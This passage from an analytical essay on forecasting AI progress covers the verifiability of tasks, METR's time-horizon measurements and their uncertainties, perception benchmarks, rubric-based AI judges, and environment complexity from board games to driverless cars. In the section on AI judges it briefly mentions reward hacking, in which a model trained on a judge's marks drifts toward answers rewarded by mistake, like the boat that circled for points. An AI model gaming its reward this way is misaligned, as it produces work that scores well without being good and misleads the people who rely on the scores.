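0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%,

and training mostly rewards mistakes. To get back to 90%, the checker could accept only about one bad solution in 1,000.

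Most benchmarks lack a continuous reward because each answer is either right or wrong. Wei suggests averaging the results over many examples. The average can rank models, but it can't rank two failed attempts at one problem. This matters for factoring large numbers. The factors certainly exist, and a single multiplication checks them. Yet nobody has publicly factored a 2,048-bit number of the kind that protects internet traffic, and a near miss gives no hint of where the answer lies. Wei's boldest prediction is that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years. Factoring lacks a continuous reward, so it doesn't count against that prediction, but it does challenge the looser claim that easy checking is enough.

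### Proofs that a program can check

The strongest evidence for the law comes from mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that AI was producing new proofs in quick succession by late November, and that Google had joined in.

One of the new results is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz credits the proof to Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The proof first ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. A machine can evidently verify a result with ease long before any person can follow it.

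These successes go further than the law's mechanism can easily explain. Developers cannot train a model on a problem at which every attempt fails, so the models must have learned most of the skill they needed for these famous unsolved problems from solved ones. That skill therefore carried over to new problems, at least within mathematics. The check still helped during the search by ruling out wrong proofs.

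A single calculation can often confirm a counterexample, whereas a proof may run to hundreds of pages, so one might also expect AI to do best at finding counterexamples. However, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which a single counterexample would have disproved. This is only one case, but Lean may well have reduced the difference by making long proofs easy to check too.

Mathematics has other advantages besides easy checking. It is written in exact symbols, it doesn't require seeing or handling objects, there is a large literature to learn from, and the leading developers have worked hard on it. AI's success in mathematics therefore fits the law but doesn't show how much easy checking contributed.

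A proof also covers only the statement someone chose to prove. For example, a program can check a proof that a piece of software never crashes, but someone has to decide that this property is worth proving.

### Tasks that call for judgement

METR tested models on decisions of that sort in its update of 20 November 2026. The length of software tasks that models can finish kept doubling every few months. Kinniment and colleagues also gave models AI research tasks whose results no program can check. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff scored them. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments.

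METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of human performance on the philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the best evaluation design by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Since none of the designs was useful, the bar was presumably lower than what METR would need for its own research.

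The raters would have used the evaluations themselves, so they were well placed to judge whether a design was useful, but only for one organisation's work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays METR's warning that it has few such tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. With a small sample, even a complete failure cannot rule out a low success rate. For example, if METR's staff had scored 20 independent designs, a true success rate of 14% would still have produced no successes one time in 20.

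The philosophical task probably uses a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which METR (2026) included among its five tasks when it tested Opus 5.5 before release. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes how its makers collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as decision theory, ethics, politics and AI safety. Human experts rated each critique on five points:

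- how central the issue it attacks is to the text;
- how successfully it attacks that issue;
- how far its claims are correct;
- how clear it is after careful reading;
- how much of it is "dead weight", unrelated to the criticism.

They also gave each critique an overall rating. The researchers then scored models both by comparing critiques of the same text in pairs and by taking each critique separately. Once the experts have rated the critiques, a program can score models instantly. But the answer key is still an opinion, so a model that disagreed with the experts because it understood the argument better would lose marks.

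Tests of a single model show a similar contrast. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in spring 2026, and the model solved some that all the public models METR had tried had failed. On a more open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR later tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and, in its summary (2026), called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". The main evidence was a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible within a budget, a task with nearly every property on Wei's list. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

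Faisal also quotes METR's Matt Putz, who told MIT Technology Review that tasks of judgement are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". When results are hard to check, it is hard to train AI on the task and hard to measure its progress. Forecasters therefore have plenty of data about the work AI learns fastest and very little about the rest.

Ordinary work inside AI companies adds some evidence, though it fits the law less neatly. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also estimates how often the company's coding agents finish such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving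 code, the software that runs finished models for users. A forecaster who knew only that programs can test code would probably have guessed the reverse. The tasks may differ in length and difficulty, but whether a task involves writing code is clearly too crude a measure of how verifiable it is.

### Easy to check and still hard to see

Perception is a more direct problem for the law, because questions about pictures can have objective answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

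Images accompany 58% of the questions, so we should expect some concentration of visual errors. If all the visual errors came from questions with images, answers to those questions were still wrong about twice as often as answers to text-only questions. Extra reasoning also helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that models had failed, so these figures cannot show how often models misread pictures in general. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants of each question and kept those that at least one of seven models had failed. Four people tried each initial question without tools, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three of them solved. After further checks, 136 families of four questions remained. On the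 initial questions that stayed in the exam, a single person was right 90.8% of the time.

The best models look weaker when they have to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models averaged 85.8%. A model that made mistakes at random on 3% of its tries would manage this only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. So each model must make most of its errors on a few questions it often gets wrong, and get most of the others right every time.

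*HumanSightBench* (2026) used a protocol meant to establish, without relying on model results, that people can solve its questions. It has 2,876 short-answer questions in seven categories, including reading text, counting and visual tracking. Models showed consistent weaknesses on these too, so the result of *Humanity's First Exam* is less likely to come only from picking questions that models had failed.

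Moravec would have recognised this pattern, in which models help to prove famous conjectures but miscount mugs. The pattern is also consistent with Wei's law if the law is about how easily developers could train the weakness away. If developers work seriously on such visual questions for a couple of years and errors remain as common, then easy checking matters less than Wei thinks.

### Scoring a task before AI masters it

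A critic could say that people call a task verifiable only after AI has mastered it, and Wei's evidence is open to this objection. He notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. That leaves few such benchmarks for comparison, so we can learn little about the effect of verifiability from AI's high success rate on the verifiable ones. A defender can also dismiss any unsolved problem as impossible, because the claim covers only tasks that are "possible to solve".

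Verifiability also changes over time. Expert referees used to spend months or years checking a new proof of a major theorem. Lean existed for years before AI could write long proofs in it, but few mathematicians translated proofs into it because doing so by hand took so much work. AI has removed much of that work, so mathematics is as verifiable as it is today partly because of AI.

A forecaster can avoid the circularity by scoring how easy each task is to check before AI masters it. The forecaster would measure how long a check takes, how much it costs, and how often two people disagree when they judge the same solutions separately. People can supply the solutions, so these measurements don't require an AI that can do the task. The forecaster could then follow pairs of tasks that take people equally long and have similar amounts of training data, but differ in how easy they are to check.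 If AI mastered the less checkable task first in half the pairs, the law would predict the order no better than chance.

Changes in the scores may be more informative than the scores themselves. Wei points out that work done beforehand can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem, and with enough test cases nobody has to read the code. A list of famous Dutch soccer players makes "name a Dutch soccer player" easier to mark, though the list will miss some correct answers. The creation of a good checker for a kind of work that never had one is probably the closest thing to a leading indicator that the law provides, because it is visible and should come before much of the training that uses the checker.

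### Grading guides and AI judges

Developers can also create checks for tasks that seem to call for judgement. Experts write a grading guide that breaks a good answer down into specific points, and an AI judge marks each one. For *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) used guides of this kind in reinforcement learning, and the resulting model did better on medical questions than one trained on a judge's single overall mark.

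If this works everywhere, the difference between verifiable and unverifiable tasks largely disappears, and the law no longer predicts which tasks AI masters first. So far, whether it works seems to depend on what information the judge has. In *Humanity's First Exam*, an AI judge compared each response with a reference answer or a grading guide. When another model audited the 5,552 responses that the judge had marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct. The audit did not cover responses that the judge had marked right, and wrongly accepted answers do the most harm in training.

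Without an answer key, the judge has to rely on its own judgement. METR's philosophical task tests this ability, and models did worse than people at it. Using the same models to reward philosophical arguments would give a noisier training signal than human raters could provide. Training also pushes a model toward whatever the judge rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake, as happened with the boat that circled for points. A grading guide helps by giving the judge narrower questions, but a poor answer can still meet every item in the guide.

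Forecasts therefore have to count expert time as part of the effort of checking an answer. AI should master a task earlier if specialists can agree on a grading guide in a week than if they would argue over one for a year, even if a program can't test the answer by itself in either case.

### Skill that carries over from checked tasks

The law would also matter much less if training on tasks whose answers are checked made models better at everything else. Models would still master mathematics first, but they might master tasks that require judgement within months. In September 2026, Forethought considered this carry-over still limited, but newer results are more mixed.

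Models have improved on work that is hard to check. METR's ratings for evaluation design rose noticeably within a year. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes reports a rise from 13% to 35%. But none of these results shows how much of the improvement carried over from training on tasks that are easy to check. OpenAI may have trained its agents on similar work, and better pretraining could have raised scores on both kinds of task.

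Among the few models tested in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, scores for judging arguments rose with general capability. Letting a model reason before it answered did not usually help and was hardly worth the extra computing, much as with the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Yet long written reasoning is very useful in mathematics, and it is what reinforcement learning on checked problems has improved most. One plausible reading is that models gain some judgement from whatever makes them more capable overall, while the particular habits they learn from checked problems transfer less to other tasks.

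A direct test would be to further train one of two copies of a base model on mathematics and code alone, then have experts rate both copies' work on evaluation design without knowing which copy produced it. If the trained copy closed much of the gap to human experts, forecasters could use progress on checkable tasks as an early sign of progress on other tasks. If it didn't, they would have to track judgement separately, with far fewer and more expensive measurements.

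## Task difficulty measured by human working time

Wei's law puts tasks in order but gives no dates. To estimate dates, forecasters need a numerical measure of difficulty, and the one they use most is the time a skilled person takes. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. People often misread it as the time a model can work by itself. Models tend to finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a model with a four-hour horizon may need only an hour or so for a task that takes a person four hours.

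### From timed tasks to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has six steps:

1. Collect tasks. Each is a self-contained piece of work, mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, that a program can score. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster.
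2. Time skilled people. METR pays professionals to work through the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.
3. Run the models. Each model attempted each task about eight times in the 2025 study, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that relates each model's success rate to the human time.
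5. Read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.
6. Plot these horizons against the models' release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, and draw a straight line through them.

The curve in the fourth step is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* describes how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The formula has the same form as the chess rating formula, with task length in place of the opponent's rating.

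For a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a *b* of 0.6, the curve gives these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

At the 80% horizon, the probability is 0.8, so *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) equals ln 4, or about 1.39. With *b* = 0.6, the task is 2.31 doublings shorter than 4 hours, which is about 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. They also found that both horizons doubled at nearly the same rate.

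The same calculation puts the 99% horizon at about 70 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the method's main developers, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because otherwise a model that failed only those tasks would seem never to reach 99%.

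A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Working time gives a good idea of how many of these tasks the model can do, but not of which ones.

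A quantity with a doubling time of *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year. A doubling time of 7 months gives a factor of about 3.3, and one of 3.6 months gives about 10.

### Three sets of measurements

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, compared with two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. If that rate continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

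In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks and removed 15, which made 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but recent progress looked faster:

| Models included | Doubling time with 170 tasks | Doubling time with 228 tasks | Growth a year with 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
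| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The faster trend came partly from lower estimates for old models. The estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. A forecaster who used the other set of tasks, or a different starting year, would have made a very different forecast from the same models.

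METR's update of November 2026 added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, which falls between the last two rows of the table. Results were somewhat worse on costlier tasks. With the longer tasks included, estimated growth was therefore slower than 17 times a year but still faster than the old rate.

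### Running out of long tasks

METR needed the longer tasks because its models had nearly outgrown the old ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. To locate the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. Without enough tasks on the far side, small accidents in the data can move the estimate a long way. The first four rows below come from Time Horizon 1.1, and the last comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

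| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

By February 2026, the set contained 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

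In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because only a handful of its tasks were that long. Suppose a model solves three out of five 16-hour tasks. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 15% to 95%. If *b* is 0.6, that corresponds to a horizon between about 2 and 450 hours. METR's actual estimates also use results from shorter tasks, which narrow the range, but only if the curve has the right shape.

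The shape of the fitted curve can have odd effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that when the data were changed so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change made the model look better than it was. Models occasionally fail at very easy tasks, and the fit accounts for these failures by flattening the whole curve, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon.

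Leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowered the same model's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the drop came from a few machine learning tasks on which the model did very well, and the researcher suspects that it mainly shows how much a small number of tasks can affect the horizon. The drop could also mean that the model had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

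A saturated set of tasks can show that a model is good, but gives little idea of how good. This is a problem for forecasters because the newest models are the best evidence of whether the trend is changing, and their time horizons are the least certain.

Adding more long tasks takes a lot of work, both to write them and to find out how long they take people. The 2025 study used more than 800 timed attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If METR wanted four successful timings for each of 30 tasks of 40 hours, and half of all attempts failed after taking just as long, it would need 240 attempts and 9,600 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work by one person.

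METR has mostly relied on estimates of human working time for long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. People usually work together on tasks that take months, but METR's tasks involve no exchanges with a person, so it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that the model matches someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone.

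### Errors in the human times

Even the measured times are rough. METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions suggests that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, because tasks whose length is overestimated are more likely to be in that group. One attempt to correct for this lowered the time horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the researcher could not rule out a reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%.

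METR treats each human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in those times affect the results, taking account of failed attempts, tasks with only a few timings, and tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. If all the human times are wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3.

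If every task really takes people twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles. The line on the chart moves up, but its slope stays the same. An error of 2.3 times equals 1.2 doublings, which shifts the forecast date for a one-month horizon by about four months at the recent doubling rate, or eight months at the old one. That shift is small for a forecast several years ahead, but a 2.3-fold error is large when deciding whether a model that is already out can do a day's work.

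Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up after six hours would probably have needed longer to finish the task. METR leaves this information out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Correcting for overestimated long tasks lowers the horizons, so it isn't obvious whether METR's published horizons are too high or too low.

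Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the measured times for long tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the measured horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 5.3 hours, or 6.5 doublings. If typical professionals needed twice the measured time for the longest tasks, the rise would be 7.5 doublings and the doubling time would be 13% shorter.

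The choice of tasks appears to matter more than the timings. When METR moved from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, twice as much as in any of ErnestScribbler's variations. METR also tested different models and used new software to run the tests, but it found that the software made little difference.

Another source of error is the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AI systems, which better predicted results left out of the fit. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are almost equally hard for AI. Elsewhere it is close to a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going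 from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Some of the fast growth in those years may be due more to the scale than to the models, but the flat stretch cannot explain the later rise from one hour to twelve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially, and they found that human time was generally a good guide to difficulty.

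*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so a chart cannot show whether one model was a bigger leap than another. That is a good reason not to read the slope as the speed of progress in general. It matters less for predicting when models will finish tasks of a certain length, provided the trend continues.

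### Whether the line will bend

In a February 2026 paper, Ge and colleagues argued that growth had already begun to slow. They fitted an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The fitted curve rises fastest in June 2025.

The logistic curve, the usual S-curve, reaches exactly half of its ceiling at its turning point. The best model METR had measured by June 2025 was o3, with a horizon of about two hours. If the horizon itself follows a logistic curve with its turning point around that date, the ceiling should be around four hours. Opus 4.5 exceeded four hours in November 2025, but its confidence interval still included that value. The whole interval for Opus 4.6 was above four hours, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

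If an S-curve instead describes the logarithm of the horizon, there would be no ceiling of four hours, but each doubling after June 2025 should have taken longer than the one before. The horizon doubled about every 4.9 months between GPT-4 and o3, and about every 3.4 months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Two models are too few to establish a rate, especially when one is near the limit of the test. The November update is better evidence because it used longer tasks. Its doubling time of 3.6 months also shows no slowdown, so the turning point did not come in June 2025.

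Growth could still level off later, since the early part of any S-curve looks exponential. METR does not fit an S-curve to its data because tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable trends to the results of Time Horizon 1.1. All four described the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

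Growth could also become faster than exponential. The developer who wrote METR's list of limitations thinks this will probably happen eventually, because an AI that could do anything a person can do would have an infinite time horizon. But the data give little indication of when the change would come or how sharp it would be.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* suggests that METR's measure already underestimates the pace of progress because it uses the same success rate at every task length. People also fail more often at longer tasks. In the 2025 study, they succeeded in 95% of attempts at tasks under a minute but only 51% at the longer ones. A model that matched people at every length would therefore still have a finite 50% horizon. The post instead measures models against human success rates and estimates that they would reach human level on METR's tasks in early 2026,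 or in late 2026 with a stronger human baseline.

This is a fair point about the measure, but the human success rates are probably the weakest part of METR's data. Many failures had little to do with task difficulty, so the comparison makes people look worse than they are. The person who made the point agrees that the human baselines need to be better.

### Clean work and vague work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, and people start them without knowing the project, which is rarely how professionals work. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix some real problems in METR's own software. The models performed as the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon in contractor time may therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes for someone who knows the project well.

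Real tasks are also messier than benchmark tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at about the same rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

If that holds for ordinary work, messiness only delays progress. For example, if messiness made the horizon eight times shorter (three doublings) and both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, models would reach any given length of messy task about 11 months after they reached it on clean tasks. But if the horizon on messy tasks doubled only every seven months, the gap would grow from 8 times to about 25 times within a year, and the trend on clean tasks would become less and less useful for predicting performance on ordinary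 work.

The evidence for equal rates is limited, because a program could score even the messiest of these tasks. METR later found that models did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. Models also did poorly on METR's judgement tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside AI companies are far shorter than METR's trend implies.

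METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. Time horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A critic of METR, in a comment on Transformer, objects that these comparisons are less independent than they look, because many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are often just as unrealistic, and developers train their models for all of these benchmarks. If so, the similar slopes may partly reflect how people build benchmarks. The differences in level are harder to explain that way. A forecaster who knows only that a task takes a person two hours could misjudge a model's time horizon for that kind of task by a factor of 100.

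## Environment complexity: from board games to workplaces and roads

Two tasks that each take a person two hours can differ in how complex their environments are. A text file stays the same while someone works on it, and all of it can be read, whereas a driver in a city has to deal with blind corners and other people. A forecaster who uses environment complexity as a marker expects AI to master simple environments before complex ones, and tracks the most complex environment in which systems work reliably.

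### What makes an environment complex

Russell and Norvig, whose textbook contained the chess forecast, classify environments with questions like these:

- Can the system observe everything that matters? A chess player can, but a poker player cannot see the opponent's cards.
- Does an action always have the same result, or does chance play a part?
- Does the environment stay the same while the system thinks? A crossword does, and traffic doesn't.
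- Does the system act alone or among other agents?
- Does it know the rules? In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of small video games, players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

Other agents can change what counts as a good solution. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that when agents have conflicting rewards, there is in general no single best way to act.

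These questions classify environments but don't measure how complex each one is. To measure complexity, researchers usually count states, where a state is a complete description of the situation. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task et al., 2023) describes this as the common approach in classical AI, which also considers the possible moves between states and how hard the goal is to reach. The number of states grows very quickly. A robot in a warehouse with 100 floor squares can be in 100 places. With three people walking around, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, arrangements. But hardly any of those arrangements matter if the robot only has to switch off the lamp beside it.

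For this reason, Doctor and colleagues separate two kinds of complexity. Intrinsic complexity exists whether or not an AI system acts, although only part of it may be relevant to a given task. Extrinsic complexity depends on the system, including its goals, planning and existing skills. A longer paper, *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023), proposes three groups of measures: dimensionality, sparsity and diversity. Roughly, these describe how many variables the environment has, how thinly the cases are spread, and how much the cases differ. The researchers hope such measures will predict how much trouble a system will have moving from one environment to another.

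Intrinsic complexity is a better marker than extrinsic complexity because people can measure it before any system attempts the task. But success also depends on extrinsic complexity, which changes with every generation of models.

The OECD took a less mathematical approach in 2025, when it published scales that rate AI from level 1 to level 5 in nine areas of ability. On the scales for robots, the higher levels partly reflect less structured settings. The OECD rated the robots of the time at level 2 for handling objects, which covers controlled settings with little clutter. Rating a robot this way doesn't require counting states. But the levels also differ in the kinds of object a robot can handle, so a rise of one level doesn't show that robots can cope with a messier room.

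### Whether size orders the games

Games are the clearest test of whether complexity predicts the order in which AI masters environments, because people can count a game's possible positions and look up when a program first beat leading players.

| Game | Approximate size | Hidden information | Program's breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit poker, two players | 10¹⁴ decision points | Yes | 2008 |
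| Draughts | 5 × 10²⁰ positions | No | 1994 |
| Chess | 10⁴⁴ positions | No | 1997 |
| No-limit poker, two players | 10¹⁶⁰ decision points | Yes | 2017 |
| Go | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions | No | 2016 |
| StarCraft II | at least 10¹⁶⁸⁵ positions | Yes | 2019 |

A decision point in poker is a situation as seen by one player, who can't see the opponent's cards. Limit poker fixes the size of each bet, and no-limit poker lets players bet any amount they have. The figure for StarCraft II comes from the original StarCraft, in which up to 400 units can each stand on any of 16,384 squares, giving 16,384⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁸⁵, arrangements. The dates also refer to different levels of achievement. The draughts program Chinook became champion when its opponent withdrew because of illness, and the StarCraft program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players but did not beat the world champion.

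Among the 15 possible pairs of the six games, programs mastered the smaller game first in 12. In the other three, the smaller game is a form of poker. Limit poker has about a millionth as many situations as draughts, but programs mastered it 14 years later. Hidden cards make a game harder than its size suggests, because the value of a bet depends on what the opponent believes and on how the player would have bet with other cards. A program therefore cannot work out the best move in one situation without considering many others.

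Size is much worse at predicting dates. Between draughts in 1994 and chess in 1997, the size of the largest game AI had mastered grew by 24 orders of magnitude, or eight a year. At that rate, AI would have mastered Go in about 2013, only three years before it did. But from chess to Go, the pace was about 6.6 orders of magnitude a year, and at that rate AI would have needed another 230 years to master StarCraft II instead of the three it took.

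The number of possible positions in a game matters much less than it once did, partly because methods have changed. According to Whittlestone and colleagues, the first reinforcement learning systems stored their policies as large tables that gave an action for each state, so they could not handle games with too many states. Neural networks can generalise, choosing sensible actions in states they have never encountered. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, it faced positions that had not come up in its training and still played them at least as well as any human expert.

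StarCraft II has hidden units and changes constantly, but like draughts, it is its own perfect simulator, so a program can play as many matches as its developers can pay for. In 2019 a program could command an army in the game in real time, while no robot could reliably clear a dinner table in an unfamiliar kitchen. A forecaster looking at the games in the table might have done better by asking which activities had a fast and exact simulator than by counting possible positions.

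### From simulation to the sea

A system developed in an inexact simulator may learn things that are not true outside it. Doctor and colleagues give the example of an underwater robot whose planning system was developed in simulation, where a change in sensor readings always meant that something important had changed. At sea, noise also changes the readings, so such a system keeps reporting that the world does not match its model and keeps making new plans. It can freeze, drift off course or lose contact with its users.

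Very little noise is enough to cause this. If a robot has ten sensors and each has a 1% chance per second of an odd reading, one will interrupt the plan about every ten seconds. The robot could not do any useful task at sea, however simple, until the engineers grouped the readings into ranges and treated every reading within a range as the same. The ocean had made it harder to tell which situation the robot was in, but had not made the planning problem harder.

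Instead of making a simulator more exact, developers can also randomly vary its friction, lighting, weights and delays between runs. A policy that works in all these versions has a good chance of working in the real world, which then resembles one more variation. OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube in 2019.

Better transfer from simulation would be an early sign of progress in robotics, but Whittlestone and colleagues noted that it could also reduce the public warning signs. A robot that learns on the street makes its first mistakes in public, whereas outsiders may not see a robot trained in simulation until it already works well. The same applies to office work when developers train agents in private copies of common programs. A forecaster who watches only public deployments then loses most of the advance warning.

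### City streets and freeways

Doctor and colleagues illustrate complexity with driverless cars, which have a long public record. City streets have far more states and more complicated interactions than highways, and they warn that methods that work on highways may fail in cities, with possibly fatal results. This suggests that driverless cars would master highways first.

By November 2026, Waymo's service seemed to work better on city streets than on freeways. Fortune reported that month that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On freeways, however, several cars had driven into a stretch that was closed for construction, and one had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding traffic back. Waymo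 says there were no injuries or collisions. On 11 November California banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway trips nationwide for the second time that year.

Doctor and colleagues distinguish complexity, the whole range of possible situations, from difficulty, the challenge of one particular novelty within that range. A freeway is simple on average, but a closed one with police cars across the lanes breaks the assumptions that make it simple. Mistakes at high speed also do more harm, which gives a regulator reason to be stricter.

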